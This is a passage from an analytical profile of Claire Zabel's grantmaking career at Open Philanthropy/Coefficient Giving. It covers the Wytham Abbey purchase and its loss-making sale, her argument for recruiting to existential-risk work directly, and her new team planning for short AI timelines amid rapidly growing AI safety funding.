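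When the purchase became widely known, many people thought it extravagant for a movement that asks others to spend carefully. They also complained that Open Philanthropy still hadn't published the grant more than a year after committing the money. Zabel attributed the delay to a backlog. She regretted that she and her colleagues had mostly discussed how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy and had thought too little about the wider movement. They had seen the house as a resource for people working on existential risk, without considering that a charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism would own it. But she still thought funders should rarely reject a good grant because it looks bad. Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, later said he had been wrong not to object.

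Good Ventures now lists two grants totalling £17,324,697, or about $23.2 million, for buying, renovating and running the house. The building accounted for about £15.0 million of this. In the year to June 2023, the house hosted about 30 workshops and conferences and the charity's Wytham fund spent £2.0 million, or about £66,000 per event excluding the purchase price. The venue therefore probably wasn't saving much money compared with renting, though the comparison is rough because the spending may include one-off repairs and services that a rental price wouldn't cover.

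In early 2024 a colleague of Zabel's reviewed the project and recommended that Open Philanthropy stop funding it and that the charity sell the house. He estimated that the events would have justified the running costs under the funding bar Open Philanthropy used when it made the grant, but not under the higher bar it adopted after FTX collapsed. A critic of the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* argued that the real motive was to protect reputations. The reviewer replied that publicity was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three.

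The charity listed the house for sale in 2024 at the price it had paid, then cut the asking price heavily on the advice of property experts. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), the house sold for £6 million in November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m amid closure* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million, the same as the guide price in Zoopla's listing, *27 bed detached house for sale*.

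The dollar figures below use the exchange rate at which Open Philanthropy converted the grants.

| | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 15.0 million | 20.1 million |
| Sale price | 6.0 million | 8.0 million |
| Loss on the building | 9.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Grants minus sale price | 11.3 million | 15.2 million |

A cost of $3 million, for example, would have meant losing about 15% of the purchase price. The actual loss was 60%, the outcome Zabel had thought unlikely, and that figure doesn't include the return the money could have earned elsewhere. One reader had estimated from local rents that this return would be at least £600,000 a year.

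Her assumption about the sale proceeds also became weaker. An extra pound for the charity saves a funder a pound only if the funder would otherwise have given it that pound. By the time of the sale, several projects had become independent and the charity was preparing to close. It planned to use some of the proceeds for its own costs and give the rest to high-impact charities. The money could still do good, but less of it would replace future grants from Open Philanthropy to the charity.

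The trustees blamed the fall in value on a weaker property market, which Zabel could hardly have predicted in 2021. But a 27-bedroom listed house has few potential buyers even in a good market, and the grant looked cheap because of the assumed resale price. Zabel doubted whether enough work had gone into valuing the building, and that was a good reason to do that work before committing the money.

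## From community growth to short AI timelines, 2022–2026

In July 2022, Zabel wrote a memo for retreat attendees arguing that efforts to recruit people to work on catastrophic risks relied too heavily on effective altruism. She kept referring people to it, and in June 2023 she published a lightly edited version, *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023), on the movement's online forum. She offered the argument as her own hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's position, and said she now believed most of it more strongly than when she wrote it.

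### The case for starting from the risks

Zabel was writing for effective altruists whose priority was existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many of them had first wanted to do good in a careful, quantitative way, then encountered arguments about the importance of the far future, and only then concluded that they should work on AI or pandemics. They had mostly recruited others by the same route. Zabel thought this had worked well and had produced many dedicated colleagues.

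By 2022, though, most of this group were worried about technologies that might arrive soon. Someone who believes a disaster could kill them and their family within a few decades doesn't need a theory about future generations to want to prevent it. In this sense, neither effective altruism nor longtermism was a "crux", a belief the conclusion depends on. Zabel asked readers to imagine waking up with no memory of how they came to the subject and then hearing the arguments about imminent risk. She doubted they would recruit people by first teaching them a demanding moral philosophy.

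She suspected that the usual approach was losing capable people who found it too philosophical or didn't like to think of themselves as do-gooders, though she had seen only hints of this. People with no interest in effective altruism did much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare, and she expected the same to be possible for existential risk.

She thought the case was stronger than it would have been ten years earlier. AI had improved visibly, and more credible people were warning about it. COVID-19 had made the danger of engineered pandemics easier to believe, and respected institutions had handled the outbreak worse than many people expected. When she published the essay, she added that AI progress now seemed the most important of these changes.

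Zabel also felt uneasy about the honesty of introducing people to a broad movement while expecting them to end up in one part of it. Some newcomers were disappointed when a movement that had looked like an accessible way to be a good person turned out to be focused on elites. Some effective altruists working on poverty or animal welfare also felt that the existential-risk side was harming their reputations and taking over shared conferences. Separate identities might help both groups.

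Zabel wanted more courses, events, organisations and personal conversations that began with the risks themselves. She was less sure about building a rival to the movement's forum, because forums work best when everybody uses the same one. She wanted recruitment through effective altruism to continue, but proposed moving a medium-sized share of the effort elsewhere for a few years. She also accepted that the goals of effective altruism and of reducing the risks could diverge. For example, effective altruists might one day decide that the welfare of digital minds mattered more than preventing misaligned AI, and the two aims might conflict. Recruits who cared only about human survival would then be less helpful to them. She thought this was a real drawback, but that the benefits outweighed it.

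The best counterargument she could think of was that relatively few of the people she knew working full-time on AI or biological risks had come because of the existential-risk message alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism, even allowing for how much recruiting the movement had done.

Like her team's 2020 survey, this evidence lacks a comparison. Funders had supported one route for years and had barely tried the other, so the number of people who arrived by each is a poor measure of what an extra dollar would achieve. That is a good reason to run the experiments Zabel wanted, but it doesn't show how much of the existing effort should move to the other route.

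### What readers replied

One commenter noted that people have an incentive not to disagree with funders, then argued that a fixed message about existential risk could delay the movement's next change in priorities. If effective altruists in the early 2010s had settled on the simple message that some charities are extremely effective, and had stopped teaching the principles behind it, they might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. The commenter conceded that priorities hadn't changed much recently.

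Another made the related point that people recruited only to work on existential risk, rather than to find the most important problem, have less reason to move on if the facts change. A group built around one cause might also become dogmatic. Zabel had partly anticipated this, and thought it unlikely that transformative technology would soon seem too implausible to justify a strong focus on the risks. The objection also matters more for a funder choosing between causes, who needs to be able to change direction, than for an engineer who protects an AI company's computers from theft, who can do useful work without ever comparing causes.

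A third commenter argued that religions and the civil rights movement had lasted because they had a well-developed philosophy behind them. He worried that without one, many people would agree with warnings about extinction but few would devote their careers to preventing it. He still thought somebody should test the idea. A woman in the same discussion was a counterexample. She had made reducing AI risk her life's mission, but she was not a longtermist and wasn't sure she was an effective altruist. She was willing to recruit people who just found the mathematics interesting. Her case shows that someone can be this committed without the philosophy, but not how common that is.

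Others thought Zabel had chosen the wrong replacement. One said that experienced professionals were more interested in specific fields, such as AI safety, than in existential risk as a category, though Zabel had written that she wanted some recruitment for specific fields too. Another objected to her proposed message that "you and your loved ones might literally die". A nuclear war that killed 90% of humanity would fit that description, but people focused on existential risk give most such disasters little attention, so recruits drawn in by the message might be surprised by how narrow the work was.

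### A new name for the team

In her essay, Zabel still called her team Longtermist EA Community Growth. By 18 October 2023, when six staff members offered to answer questions online in *AMA*, it had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so the name probably changed between June and October. Open Philanthropy also renamed the team's division from Longtermism to Global Catastrophic Risks. When it advertised jobs that autumn, it mentioned the old names but did not explain the changes.

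The new names fit Zabel's argument, but her essay may not have caused them. The change went well beyond her team, and there were other possible motives. Zabel thought that effective altruism had recently lost much or all of its public relations advantage over existential risk.

Open Philanthropy now described the team's purpose as increasing the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events and helping them succeed. Some of the team's recent grants already supported projects that introduced people to the risks first, as Zabel had recommended, including student groups for AI alignment research at Harvard and MIT and online courses in AI safety and biosecurity. The team also continued to fund the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours.

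In the same round of hiring, Zabel was looking for a chief of staff, who might help find people to turn some of the team's programs into independent organisations. These programs included its fellowship for university organisers and its funding for translations of influential writing. The team thought such programs would do better with their own focused staff. It also wanted to run its survey continuously rather than every few years, to learn sooner which projects were working and cut funding for those that weren't.

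### Handing over, and overseeing biosecurity

Zabel left the team a few months later. Berger announced in early 2024, in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*, that she had decided to step down after more than five years. She had spent the past year looking for a chance to step back and explore other options, and the team had now grown and matured enough to allow it. She would stay at Open Philanthropy while she decided what to do next.

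She had wanted to leave the charity board for about as long, so she seems to have wanted a change in both roles from around early 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed. Berger didn't attribute her move to the collapse or any other particular event.

Eli Rose, who had written up the team's survey, became the team's interim leader while Open Philanthropy searched for a permanent one. He later got the job, and his Coefficient Giving staff page, *Eli Rose*, now lists him as the program director who leads the team and oversees its grants.

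Zabel continued to oversee the biosecurity team, a role Coefficient Giving dates to 2023–2024. Andrew Snyder-Beattie already led the team in 2023, so Zabel probably supervised him and handled larger decisions, while he set the team's direction and chose most of its grants.

Zabel may have taken on supervising biosecurity because of a gap in senior management. Karnofsky formally stepped down as co-chief executive in July 2023, and Howie Lempel didn't become interim head of the catastrophic-risk division until early 2024. Zabel was an obvious person to supervise biosecurity in the meantime because she had worked on it herself, but Open Philanthropy hasn't said that the gap was the reason.

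### Planning for an early arrival

Zabel's next team, which began in 2025, focused on AI, a subject she had already done some work on. In 2019 she and Luke Muehlhauser, who now leads the organisation's AI policy grantmaking, wrote about careers in information security for people concerned with catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy was still recommending the piece in October 2024.

The new team probably became public in autumn 2025. On 15 October, Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) listed technical safety research, policy and capacity building as the areas its AI program would continue to support, and did not mention short timelines. A month later, Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, advertised for a chief of staff to help Zabel with a new team for projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI came soon. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating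 Transformative AI* now lists such projects as a fourth area and names Zabel as one of the program's four leaders.

The organisation's other AI teams each have a theme, such as technical research or policy, and aim for work that makes sense whether transformative AI arrives soon or much later. Zabel's team can work on any theme but focuses on one possible future. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* describes that future as one in which transformative AI arrives before most of the people who will have to deal with it understand how fast the technology is moving. By mid-2026 the organisation considered this plausible within one to four years.

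The team also relies less on grants than the others do, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*. It might plan a new organisation and then look for someone to start it, bring together people who should be talking to each other, or work with a company where a charity wouldn't be suitable. Zabel's earlier program had moved from judging proposals to creating its own funding programs, and the new team goes further in that direction.

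Two lines of research show what this could involve. Coefficient Giving's June 2026 job advertisement, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, sought people to look for projects that could make good use of billions of dollars. One question was how nonprofits could get access to computing power during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The other line of research was about physical technologies that AI might bring forward, such as nanotechnology or machines that copy themselves. Researchers would ask which of these could be decisive, when they might arrive, and what else might hold them back, such as a shortage of particular metals.

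Coefficient Giving was not sure that timelines were short, but it built a team around that possibility because the evidence had moved in that direction, being unprepared would probably be much worse than preparing unnecessarily, and much of the work would be useful anyway. As evidence for short timelines, it cited a finding by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours.

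Favoring projects that are most useful on short timelines doesn't require certainty that transformative AI will arrive soon. Suppose one project would do 10 units of good if it arrived within four years and 1 unit otherwise, while another would do 3 units in either case. The first is the better choice if the chance of an early arrival is above about 22%. The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends on numbers that Coefficient Giving hasn't published, including its estimate of that chance. The third reason also weakens the case for a separate team, because the thematic teams could fund anything that is equally useful on every timeline. The best argument for Zabel's team is that it could do work the thematic teams would leave undone or do too late.

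It is too early to judge the team's results. The organisation's accounts of the team describe the kinds of project it might take on but don't name any project it has completed or grant it has made. Most of these accounts are job advertisements, so the organisation had a reason to make the work sound important. They also give an outsider less to check than Zabel's 2022 post about her earlier program did.

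The known staff include Max Daniel, a senior program officer who previously worked at research organisations in the effective altruism movement, according to Coefficient Giving's *Max Daniel*. Coefficient Giving's *Moritz von Knebel* lists von Knebel as the team's chief of staff and dates his arrival to May 2026. Applications for that post had closed six months earlier, in November 2025. That is a long gap for a team that thinks it may have as little as one year, though Coefficient Giving had said it would wait for the best candidate. In 2022 Zabel had counted slow hiring among her mistakes.

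### Much more money, and too few people to spend it

Zabel started the team during a very rapid expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the following totals for the organisation's commitments, not for spending by Zabel or her team.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
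| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |

The first row probably leaves out most AI policy grants. The policy team moved over $140 million in 2025. Adding that to the two figures for the year gives about $556 million, which fits the "well over $500M" that Rosenfeld and his co-author expected for AI and biosecurity together.

In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to the work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. The organisation approved a $10 million grant for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation about it.

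These conditions resemble those of early 2022, when Zabel argued for time-effectiveness and money was not yet scarce. Coefficient Giving again described people, not funding, as its biggest constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 forum post by one of its staff, reported that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but depended on very few advisers to find things to fund.

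In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also responded to the shortage by launching Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Ryan Fugate led the project. Zabel's team also looks for founders, but Project Tailwind is a separate initiative.

Much of the expected money can't be given away yet. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies listing their shares. Coefficient Giving also said it didn't know how much new money would appear, or when. Zabel's researchers are therefore looking for ways to spend money that may never arrive, because if AI timelines are short, waiting until the money is certain might leave no time to work out how to spend it.
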